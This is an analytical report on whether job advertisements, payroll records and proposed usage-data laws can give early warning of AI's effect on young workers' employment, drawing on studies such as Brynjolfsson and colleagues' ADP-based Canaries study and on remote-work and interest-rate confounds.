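U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* on 30 April. It would let AI providers and their business customers send usage statistics to the Labor Department, which would combine them in a public database and report to Congress once a year. The statistics could cover the type of task, the state or city, the user's age group and changes over time. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

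Participation would be voluntary, so the bill does not mandate disclosure. Federal agencies could not treat a company less favorably for declining to take part. If a participant knowingly misrepresented its data, the department could seek a court order against it, but the bill sets no fine.

Under the bill, participants could submit only information at least 91 days old. OpenAI published ChatGPT figures for September on 26 October, while a complete set for September could not reach the department until 30 December. The Ohio firm's data on AI use in January could arrive on 2 May, four months before the missing trainees affected the payroll. But the bill sets no deadline for adding data to the public database, so the remaining lead time could easily be lost. Companies could still publish their own figures sooner.

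The department also could not reveal which provider had supplied which data. Suppose accounting makes up 2 per cent of one provider's 3 million messages and 6 per cent of another's 1 million, or 3 per cent of the combined total. If the second provider withdrew, the published share would fall to 2 per cent even if nobody had changed how they used AI. The department could correct for this, but outsiders could not, because they wouldn't have separate figures for each provider.

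Without these restrictions, detailed figures from a small town might expose a single employer or its clients, and recent figures for a named provider could show competitors which markets it was winning. Older data are less useful to a rival. The bill's stated purposes include protecting privacy, confidential business information and competition, and it exempts submissions from freedom-of-information requests. Companies might refuse to take part without such protection.

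Combining the data protects companies only if enough of them participate. If only two took part, each could work out the other's figures by subtracting its own from the total. The department might then have to publish broader categories or withhold some results.

The list of suggested statistics omits whether people use AI for automation or assistance, which is a more basic weakness. It also mainly covers how use is distributed among tasks. If every kind of use doubled, that distribution wouldn't change, so a reader would need the total number of requests to see the growth.

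Another provision of the bill could help more by setting up a working group to improve public labour-market data that combine age and occupation. Economists need such data to check whether a rise in AI use has affected young workers in particular occupations.

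## Do job advertisements show the change before employment does?

Job advertisements rarely mention age, but many state the occupation and the years of experience required, so researchers can use them to track openings for beginners. The Ohio accounting firm's missing advertisement would be noticeable in February, seven months before its payroll changed. Whether this works for a whole economy depends on how companies count advertisements and how closely the count follows hiring.

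### From an advertisement to a statistic

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of the number of advertisements on its site, set at 100 on 1 February 2020. According to *Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database, each value is a seven-day average, and Indeed removes the seasonal pattern it observed from 2017 to 2019. On 23 September 2026 the series ran to 18 September, a lag of five days.

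If graduate recruitment now happens at a different time of year, the seasonal adjustment will create false rises and falls. The job site Indeed also changed its method in January 2021 and recalculated its earlier figures, so anyone who tests an alarm on the current series is using some numbers that nobody had at the time.

Lightcast covers more of the market. Its sources are thousands of job boards, recruitment websites and employers' own sites, according to *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026). One vacancy can appear on several of them, so software has to recognise the copies, typically by comparing the employer, job title, place and text. The software may count one job twice if it misses a copy, or merge two real vacancies at the same office if it matches advertisements too readily.

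Software also assigns each advertisement to an occupation. "Staff accountant" is easy to classify, but a "finance associate" could be an accountant, an analyst or a clerk. The experience required is even harder to determine because many advertisements don't mention it. Suppose that out of 100 advertisements, 40 require three years or less, 20 require more and 40 don't state a requirement. The junior share is 67 per cent if a researcher excludes the last group and 80 per cent if the researcher counts them all as junior. Lambert and Schindler instead give extra weight to advertisements that state a requirement and resemble those that don't.

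### The official count of openings

In its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many positions were open on the last business day of the month. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *October jobs openings report shows slight uptick with 7.67 million open positions*, a position counts only if it exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting outsiders for it. These conditions exclude advertisements for jobs that don't exist, but they also exclude the Ohio firm's trainee posts, which the firm advertises in February and fills in September, so the survey would miss that early signal.

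| | Indeed | Lightcast | Official survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Advertisements on one site | Advertisements from thousands of sites | Open positions |
| Detail | Occupational group, place | Occupation, employer, place, experience | Industry, region, size of workplace |
| Timing | Daily, about 5 days late | Updated every two weeks | Monthly, about a month late |

The survey doesn't report openings by occupation, which is its biggest weakness for tracking AI. Its sample is also so small that it can miss moderate changes. Openings in health care and social assistance fell by 115,000 in May 2026, but a change had to reach about 204,000 to be statistically significant (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

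Job openings can rise while hiring falls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026) reports that openings rose by 214,000 in October, to their highest level since May 2024. Employers hired about 5.4 million people that month, 104,000 fewer than in September.

### Why advertisements should fall first

Employment is a stock that hiring adds to over time, so a cut in hiring reduces it only gradually. Suppose a company has 100 junior staff, and 30 leave and are replaced each year. If it halves its recruitment, its advertisements could fall by 50 per cent at once, but junior employment would fall by only about 5 per cent in the first four months.

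Job advertisements are most useful as an early sign when employers adjust by hiring less. ProMarket reports that Swedish employers with high AI exposure cut their hiring of people aged 22 to 25, while the change in departures was about a quarter as large. This could be because Swedish law makes it hard to dismiss established staff, but the pattern is similar in American data.

Few studies have measured how long job advertisements change before employment does. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), which linked résumés to job advertisements, provides the best evidence. At firms that adopted AI, total advertisements began to fall relative to other firms in the first quarter of 2023, the same quarter in which junior employment began to fall. Any lead was therefore too short to appear in quarterly data. However, the advertisements did not record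 seniority, so an earlier fall in junior openings could have gone unnoticed.

A cruder comparison suggests a longer lead. Indeed's economists place the peak of the labour market in May 2022, and average junior employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample did not start falling until about mid-2023. But this is one episode, and the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, so advertisements may have given a year's warning of a slowdown that had little to do with AI.

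### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger searched almost 200 million American job advertisements, from 281,111 firms, for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering". About 603,000 matched. They then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into a firm's work, which left about 132,000, or one in every 1,500 of the original advertisements.

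A firm counted as an adopter if it had posted at least one of these. The 10,433 adopters made up under 4 per cent of firms but 16 per cent of employment. The remaining firms formed the comparison group and averaged 108 employees, compared with 546 for adopters. Junior employment had followed similar paths in the two groups before 2023.

Six quarters after the fall began, junior employment at adopters was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept growing faster than at the other firms, as it had since 2015. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found a relative fall of about 9 per cent when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and allowed each industry its own trends. The fall in adopters' junior employment was concentrated in occupations with high AI exposure.

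Most of the fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Firms that adopted generative AI hired 4 fewer juniors per quarter relative to other firms, which Hosseini and Lichtinger describe as a fall of about 80 per cent. However, they calculate that percentage from an average of 5.06 junior hires per quarter, which appears to cover all firms. Adopters are larger and typically hired about 15 juniors per quarter, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25 per cent.

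A firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist could serve as a warning. Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of that advertisement and found that junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 per cent lower after eight quarters. This is the longest lead they measured. It is an average over thousands of firms, though, and one advertisement is a poor guide to what a particular firm will do.

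The group's junior employment also began to fall before most of the adopters had posted an AI advertisement. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first one before 2023, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the time the fall began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. But if many firms had done this, junior employment should have fallen before their first AI advertisement, and the comparison by date found no significant fall. Firms may also have overestimated AI, in which case their hiring cuts would have been a false alarm and they might later resume hiring.

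Résumé data would lag in a real-time warning system because people update their profiles late. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the data in May 2025 and again in April 2026 to capture jobs that people had added since.

### The case for remote work

Juniors learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, and managers can supervise them more easily in person. Remote work could therefore make juniors less attractive to hire even if AI had no effect. Remote work is also most common in the occupations with high AI exposure. Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two, with software developers near the top of both rankings and janitors near the bottom.

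If remote work lowered the junior share of hires by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, and AI had no effect, a study that measured only AI exposure would still find a fall of about 1.5 points per standard deviation, because the two exposures have a correlation of about 0.77. The study could then wrongly attribute that fall to AI.

Lambert and Schindler tested for this with 243 million new hires and 407 million advertisements from the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated the change in the junior share of hires associated with one standard deviation of exposure, comparing 2023–25 with earlier years.

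| Change in junior share of new hires, in percentage points | Measured alone | Measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-work exposure, across firms | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| AI exposure, across firms | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Remote-work exposure, across regions and occupations | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| AI exposure, across regions and occupations | −1.34 | −0.41 |

The share of advertisements asking for no more than three years' experience gave a similar result, except that the estimate for AI became slightly positive. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors, by about 1 to 1.3 points, than firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI. In the UK, however, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring in one of the two designs.

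This is strong evidence against studies that rely on AI exposure alone. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because the remote-work measure records what employers offered, while the AI measure estimates what a language model could do. Lambert and Schindler had no large-scale measure of actual AI use. Their simulations suggest that random error in the AI scores would rarely produce their result, but the scores could also be systematically wrong, for instance if they are high for occupations in which firms have barely adopted AI.

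Hosseini and Lichtinger avoid part of this problem by identifying adopters from the firms' own job advertisements. But adopters may also have more remote staff, and the paper's main tests deal with interest rates and the technology boom instead of remote work. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the decline in young workers' employment in payroll data remains after controlling for remote work, so the disagreement isn't settled.

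### How to separate AI from remote work

The two explanations predict different things when a firm changes only one of its practices.

| What happens | If AI reduces junior hiring | If remote work does |
|---|---|---|
| An office-based firm adopts AI | Junior hiring falls | Little change |
| A remote firm makes no use of AI | Little change | Junior hiring stays low |
| A firm brings its staff back to the office | Little change | Junior hiring recovers |
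| AI models improve | Junior hiring falls further | Little change |

Testing these predictions requires records of AI use and remote work for the same firms. The best test would be a firm whose head office ordered staff back to in-person work for reasons unrelated to hiring, such as the end of a lease.

The wording of advertisements can also help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. If AI is replacing juniors' work, the tasks it does well should disappear from junior advertisements, whereas remote work gives firms no obvious reason to remove those tasks in particular. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,000 advertisements to standard lists of tasks and found that the tasks most exposed to AI had become rarer in the junior advertisements of firms that adopted it, relative to those of other firms. Senior advertisements showed no such change. The result for juniors supports the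 AI explanation, but it was only marginally significant.

The timing of the decline in junior hiring does not settle whether remote work or AI caused it. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter Forked Lightning, dates the relative decline to early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November. Lambert and Schindler, whose chart the newsletter reproduces, date the downward break to late 2022. The newsletter also argues that remote work may have prepared the way for AI by putting routine office tasks into a form that machines could read. In that case, both would be causes, and junior hiring should fall most at firms that have remote staff and use AI.

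*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that remote work was at a record low in November. If junior hiring stays weak as remote work declines, the remote-work explanation will become less convincing, although firms may take years to rebuild their training.

### What else moves the count

An employer may advertise a job that doesn't exist, perhaps to collect résumés for later. A constant share of such advertisements would not affect an index, but a change in the share would. If the share rose from 20 to 30 per cent while real vacancies stayed the same, the total number of advertisements would rise by 14 per cent.

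One advertisement can also lead to several hires. The Ohio firm might recruit all 20 trainees with a single advertisement, and it would still post one if it cut its intake to five. Advertisements therefore show a complete stop in hiring better than a partial cut, especially at large employers with yearly graduate schemes.

Indeed's index also depends on its share of the job advertising market. If that share fell from 50 to 45 per cent, the index would drop by 10 per cent with no change in hiring. Lightcast collects from more sources, which reduces this problem, but adding or losing a large source can have a similar effect.

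Interest rates affect the number of real vacancies, so counting vacancies more accurately can't remove their effect. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely circulated chart in which US share prices rise by more than 70 per cent after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30 per cent. Many people blamed AI for the fall in openings, but borrowing costs had also risen sharply. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether firms that adopted AI were unusually sensitive to unexpected rate rises between 2015 and 2021 and found no sign of it. This is reassuring, but the test covers no period like 2022–23, when the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points. Technology firms had also hired too many people after the pandemic, and an Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive attributes part of the fall in their advertisements to this.

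AI tools could distort the count of job advertisements in either direction. An employer that can write an advertisement in seconds might post ten versions of one vacancy, each for a different town, and de-duplication software may count them as separate vacancies. Applicants can also use AI to flood employers with applications, and some employers may respond by recruiting through personal contacts, which would remove their vacancies from the data. Neither effect has a reliable estimate yet.

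### Could employers manipulate the data?

Posting a job advertisement costs little, and employers have several reasons to advertise jobs they are not trying to fill. An advertisement can make a struggling company look as if it is growing, or persuade overworked staff that help is coming. US employers who sponsor a foreign worker for permanent residence usually have to advertise the job even if they want to keep the person already doing it. These advertisements make data on job postings overstate the demand for new workers.

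A single company could easily distort a measure like Hosseini and Lichtinger's, in which one advertisement makes a firm an adopter, though it could hardly move a national index. A company that wanted to impress investors would have a reason to post such an advertisement. Others may mention AI because it is fashionable, without any intent to deceive. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that Australian job advertisements mentioning AI skills rose by 72.6 per cent in the year to October 2026, while all advertisements fell by 6.4 per cent. Some of these jobs will involve a lot of AI, but for others only the wording of the advertisement may have changed.

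### Software jobs in 2026

Total job advertisements in America have declined slowly. In January they were 4.4 per cent above their February 2020 level and 5.9 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research group. By June they had fallen to about the February 2020 level.

Advertisements for software jobs have moved in the opposite direction. Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertisements for developers rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, and June 2026. Advertisements overall fell by 7 per cent over the same period. The software index (February 2020 = 100) started at only about 63, so even after the rise it was 27.5 per cent below its February 2020 level. The rise may have ended, since Rachitsky found in November that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled.

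Other occupations with high AI exposure followed the same pattern. Between May 2022 and May 2026, advertisements generally fell most in the most exposed occupations, although they also generally recovered most there in the final year. An alarm based on advertisements in these occupations could therefore have gone off in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and then weakened in 2025 and 2026 as AI became far more capable.

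The recovery in software advertisements did little for beginners. Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 per cent, with some overlap. This helps explain why Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported both a 15 per cent rise in software listings and a 20 per cent fall in young developers' employment.

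A better warning indicator would compare junior with senior advertisements within each occupation. A rise in interest rates that reduced both equally would then not affect the comparison, but one that reduced junior advertisements more would. Employers could still distort the comparison by asking for five years' experience and then hiring someone with two.

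## How early do payroll records show a change?

A company's payroll shows who started work, whatever its job advertisements asked for. But the Ohio accounting firm's payroll would change seven months later than its advertisements, so payroll data can give early warning only if they are published quickly and in enough detail to show young accountants separately.

### What a payroll processor records

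ADP runs payrolls for more than 500,000 American employers with over 26 million staff, about one in six US workers. Its files show how much each person was paid and when, their year of birth, usually their job title, and basic facts about the employer, such as its industry. Brynjolfsson writes in *How representative is ADP employment data?* that ADP can distinguish people who are on a payroll from people who received pay in a given period. The two counts differed during the pandemic, when many employers kept staff on their books without paying them.

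ADP's databases update continuously, so the lag depends mostly on what ADP and its partners choose to publish.

| Data | Detail | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|
| ADP files sent to the Federal Reserve until August 2025 | Anonymised employment and earnings | About a week |
| ADP's public weekly estimate | Change in total private employment, averaged over four weeks | 17 days for the first release |
| ADP's detailed weekly series | Industry, region, size of employer | A month |
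| Stanford's study of young workers | Occupation and age | About six weeks for the August 2026 edition |
| Official near-complete count of jobs | Industry, region, size of employer | Five or six months |

Coinlive relayed the one-week figure from a Wall Street Journal reporter. The 17 days run from 11 October 2025, when the first four-week period ended, to 28 October, when ADP released the data for it. CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed* describes that release.

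ADP's clients are larger than the average employer and more concentrated in manufacturing and the Northeast, and they tend to grow faster. For its national estimate, ADP reweights its figures by industry, state and size to match the official count, and adjusts for its clients' faster growth. Brynjolfsson, who helps produce the estimate, says that after revisions it was only 14,000 jobs below the official one for the first half of 2025. Single months match less well; the Economic Policy Institute found that ADP's monthly changes since 2010 account for 58 per cent of the variation in official private-sector changes.

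### The Canaries study

ADP's national estimate doesn't break jobs down by occupation or age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the underlying records to track both. It includes only firms with pay records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because otherwise a company with 1,000 staff that switched to ADP would look like 1,000 new jobs. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

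ADP assigns its clients' roughly 7,000 standardised job titles to occupations. The economists sorted these occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts fully towards an occupation's score if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so. Cleaners and construction labourers are in the least exposed group, and software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed. The economists also split workers into six age bands, the youngest being 22 to 25.

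| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

If young workers' employment in exposed occupations had grown as fast as in less exposed ones, 100 jobs would have become 110. They became 89 instead, and

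89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81,

which is a shortfall of 19 per cent. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Among the young, the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI for automation.

The calculation assumes that less exposed occupations show how exposed ones would otherwise have fared. But a graduate who can't find a job in accounting may take one in a warehouse, which lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group. If the whole gap came from such moves, then without them both groups would have followed the age group's total, which fell by 2 per cent. That would put exposed employment only about 9 per cent below its expected level.

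Missing job titles add some uncertainty. About 30 per cent of the records lack one, and the economists filled the gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records where they could. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 per cent with this correction and by 8 per cent without it. The pattern across age groups was similar either way.

To find out whether firms were hiring less or losing more staff, the economists counted a hire whenever a worker appeared on a firm's payroll after being absent the month before, and a separation whenever one disappeared. Young workers' separation rate fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, so the employment gap came from hiring. Base pay grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

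### Why totals hide the gap

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample that Stanford uses for its monthly updates. Even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19 per cent shortfall would have removed only

0.074 × 0.19 ≈ 1.4 per cent

of total employment. In fact, about 57 per cent of young workers were in the two most exposed groups, which reduces the figure to about 0.8 per cent. In a sample of 4.6 million workers, that is roughly 37,000 missing jobs over 43 months, during which total employment grew by about 6 per cent.

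The monthly effect is even harder to see, at about 0.02 per cent of employment, or about 25,000 jobs a month if applied to the whole private sector. By comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates for May and June 2025 by a combined 280,000 jobs.

The same arithmetic helps explain why studies of the whole workforce have found so little change. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* describes an October 2025 study by the Brookings Institution and the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University. The study found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure had remained largely steady since ChatGPT's release, and it found no pattern of rising exposure among the unemployed. A 2026 Budget Lab study that allowed for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations found no relationship between AI exposure and changes in total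 employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread loss of jobs, so the results are compatible. In Stanford's sample, the two most exposed groups held 66 per cent of all jobs in November 2022. If those groups lost jobs equal to 0.8 per cent of total employment, their share would fall only to 65.7 per cent, a change of 0.3 percentage points that a household survey could easily miss.

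The Yale results are still useful evidence against a large effect on workers of all ages. If the 19 per cent shortfall had applied to everyone in the exposed occupations, total employment would have been about 13 per cent lower than expected, which would have shown up in any national survey.

A change in a broader age group can also be hard to see in total employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used the monthly household survey and found that a standard increase in an occupation's AI exposure went with about 8 per cent fewer workers under 30. Because under-30s are about a quarter of all workers, this amounts to only about 2 per cent of total employment. This decline also seemed to come from fewer people entering the occupations.

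Employment in a narrow age band responds faster to a change in hiring than total employment does, because people soon age out of the band. If an employer stopped hiring anyone under 26, about a quarter of its 22- to 25-year-olds would age out each year. A band covering all working ages would lose only a few per cent a year through retirement.

### Nearly three years to publication

The gap in the raw data began to open around the start of 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published it in August 2025, about 33 months after that release. Their newest data were about a month old, so slow publication explains very little of the delay. For most of that time, nobody had published an analysis that split the records by both age and AI exposure. ADP Research had given a partial warning in 2024, when it found that the United States employed fewer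 software developers that January than six years earlier.

The delay is shorter if AI's effect began later. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) compares occupations within the same firm, which removes any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. With this control, the decline became significant only in 2024, and the paper attributes at least part of the earlier decline to other causes. Measured from 2024, the delay before publication was between 8 and 19 months.

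A monthly dashboard could have shown the gap sooner. By June 2026 young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth had grown 17.9 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the gap had grown steadily, it would have exceeded two standard errors after about 17 months, in April 2024. With six weeks allowed for publication, the dashboard would have given a warning more than a year before the first paper. The warning might have come even earlier, because the standard error was probably smaller over a shorter period.

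Stanford launched such a dashboard with ADP in 2026. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes its purpose as tracking the pattern the economists had found the summer before.

The headline number also changed between editions, partly because the economists changed their method.

| Edition | Data up to | Headline decline | Shortfall by the August 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13%, comparing occupations within firms | 15% |
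| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16%, comparing occupations within firms | Not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19%, without controls | 19% |

Measured the same way throughout, the gap widened from 15 to 19 per cent in 11 months. The comparison within firms has become less certain since the economists repeated the original test on improved data in the August 2026 edition. The estimated decline for the most exposed fifth was less than half as large as before and no longer statistically significant. For the second most exposed fifth, it was about 12 per cent and remained significant. Anyone who had based a warning on the original estimate for the most exposed fifth would have had to reconsider it a year later.

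### A decline that began in 2020

Before ChatGPT's release, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was already falling relative to the least exposed. It had risen during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. By November 2022 it had returned to its 2018–19 level, and by June 2026 it was another 17 points lower.

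These figures imply an average fall of about 0.45 points a month before ChatGPT and 0.40 points a month afterwards. An alarm based on the speed of the decline would therefore have gone off before the public had access to the technology it was supposed to detect. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a reversal of the pandemic boom should have stopped once the exposed occupations returned to their earlier level. Instead, the decline continued for more than three years. This is a good argument that the pandemic wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that AI caused the rest, and it depends on 2018 and 2019 being a normal baseline.

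Higher interest rates are another possible cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. In *The Trouble with Timing*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call it implausible that AI reduced employment immediately after ChatGPT's release. They are economists at Google, which sells AI, and they place the turning point months before the release, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026).

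The Stanford economists found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity left the gap almost unchanged. However, their measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss an effect on software companies that had depended on cheap finance. But the decline continued after rates stabilised and then fell, which is harder to explain by interest rates alone.

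A general fall in hiring would also hurt young workers first, even if layoffs didn't rise. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which new entrants struggle to find a first job. The effect could be larger in exposed occupations because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and employers replace more of their young workers each year. Suppose an exposed occupation replaces 40 of its 100 young workers each year, while another, which people usually enter at 18, replaces 20 of its 100. If every employer cut hiring by a quarter, the first would have 10 fewer young workers after a year and the second 5 fewer. The economists reply that there is a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

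The dashboard's 21 October 2026 update gives some evidence of a broader slowdown. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports the following yearly changes in employment for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Group | Average since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

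Employment in the most exposed occupations fell faster in the past year, but the least exposed occupations weakened even more, so the gap between the two widened more slowly. It grew by 1.8 percentage points for women, compared with an average of 5.8 a year since 2022, and by 4.2 points for men, compared with 5.2. The least exposed fifth has only 6.4 per cent of the sample's jobs, so one year's change may not mean much. If its weakness continued, a general shortage of jobs for young people would become a more likely explanation.

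### The education problem

The economists compared the most and least exposed occupations, controlling for other characteristics that might explain the gap. Controlling for education weakens the result most.

| Control | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
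| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

With all three controls, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the result is compatible with no effect.

The smaller estimate, which controls for education, is better if hiring of graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic leaving them less well prepared. But language models are especially good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. If AI reduces hiring because graduates' work consists of such knowledge, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Education and exposure to AI are also hard to separate in the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

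The economists compared occupations with similar levels of education. Where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. A decline in how well graduates are prepared can't easily explain that difference. Where more than 70 per cent have degrees, young people's employment fell by similar amounts regardless of exposure, which looks more like a general slump in graduate work.

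Comparing graduates in different subjects avoids some of this problem. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. The payroll study found similar pay growth in more and less exposed occupations, but it would miss a drop in pay that came from graduates taking different kinds of job.

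Such moves could also keep unemployment low. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking did not change the result.

### Weaker results in national surveys

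The monthly household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, too few to check the payroll study properly. The Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey is much larger, so the Stanford economists used it to compare employment growth from 2022 to 2024. The table shows growth in the most exposed fifth minus growth in the least exposed fifth, for workers aged 22 to 25.

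| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The national gap is so small that it could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for office industries but differ for schools, hospitals and government. Those employers may have offered young people office jobs exposed to AI that a sample of private payroll clients largely misses.

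Young people in office industries are overrepresented in ADP's sample, but this explains little of the difference. Giving each sector its national weight would reduce ADP's overall gap only from about 13 to 11 points. Changes in the survey's weights explain some of the rest. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates in 2024 to reflect a better count of migrants, and the revision affected some groups more than others. If the economists count respondents without weighting them, the national gap grows from 1.9 to 4.2 points, which is still less than a third of ADP's figure.

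Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a larger gap in other public data. They used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census series built largely from wage records, to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries was about 16 per cent lower than expected from the other three groups. When they compared occupations instead, using the monthly household survey, the gap was 12 per cent. That gap shrank to 2 per cent and was no longer significant when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

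Meng and Chen then applied the industry comparison to two earlier recessions and their aftermath, before generative AI existed. The gap was about 15 per cent after the 2001 recession and 18 per cent after the 2008–09 recession. A recession can produce a gap of this size without generative AI, so the gap by itself is a poor signal of AI.

In the two earlier recessions, older workers also lost jobs in the exposed industries. This time their employment there rose slightly, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a small fall. An alarm that went off only when young workers' employment fell and older workers' held steady might therefore have avoided both false alarms, but two recessions are too few to show how reliable that rule would be.

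A Brookings review concludes that the evidence on AI's current effects is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgment about whether AI caused the decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed office jobs, but the decline itself appears in both ADP's and the Census Bureau's data.

### Firms that stay with ADP

Keeping the same firms throughout the study creates its own distortion, because only surviving firms stay in the sample. Employment in the fixed sample grew by 6.3 per cent from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the 3.1 per cent growth in national payrolls. When the economists let firms enter and leave, employment in the sample fell by 3.7 per cent, partly because firms can leave ADP without closing.

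The main result was similar in both samples, so the survivors alone don't explain it. But neither sample covers small new companies well. Some entry-level work could have moved to start-ups that use another payroll provider. If so, the study would overstate the national loss. Or companies built around AI could be taking customers from firms outside the sample, causing job losses that don't appear in ADP's data.

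The dashboard has a similar limit. At launch it covered 25,000 firms with five years of records, about 5 per cent of the employers ADP serves. Each month the five-year window moves forward and the set of firms changes, so a new reading can differ from the last even if no employer has changed its hiring. By the end of 2027 the window will no longer include November 2022, the dashboard's baseline month. Stanford plans to use a larger, reweighted sample.

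### Depending on one company

The Federal Reserve began receiving ADP's payroll data in 2018 and used them to build its own weekly measure of employment. On 28 August 2025, Fed Governor Christopher Waller cited that measure in a speech. ADP then stopped providing the data, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Loss of ADP Labor Statistics Adds to Data Vacuum* (2025). ADP's chief economist declined to explain why.

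A government shutdown soon halted most official statistics, and Fortune (2025) reported that the Fed was preparing to set interest rates with almost no economic data. In a letter to ADP, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a report that Fed Chair Jerome Powell had urgently asked the company to reverse its decision. In late October ADP began publishing its weekly estimate, but it gives only a national total.

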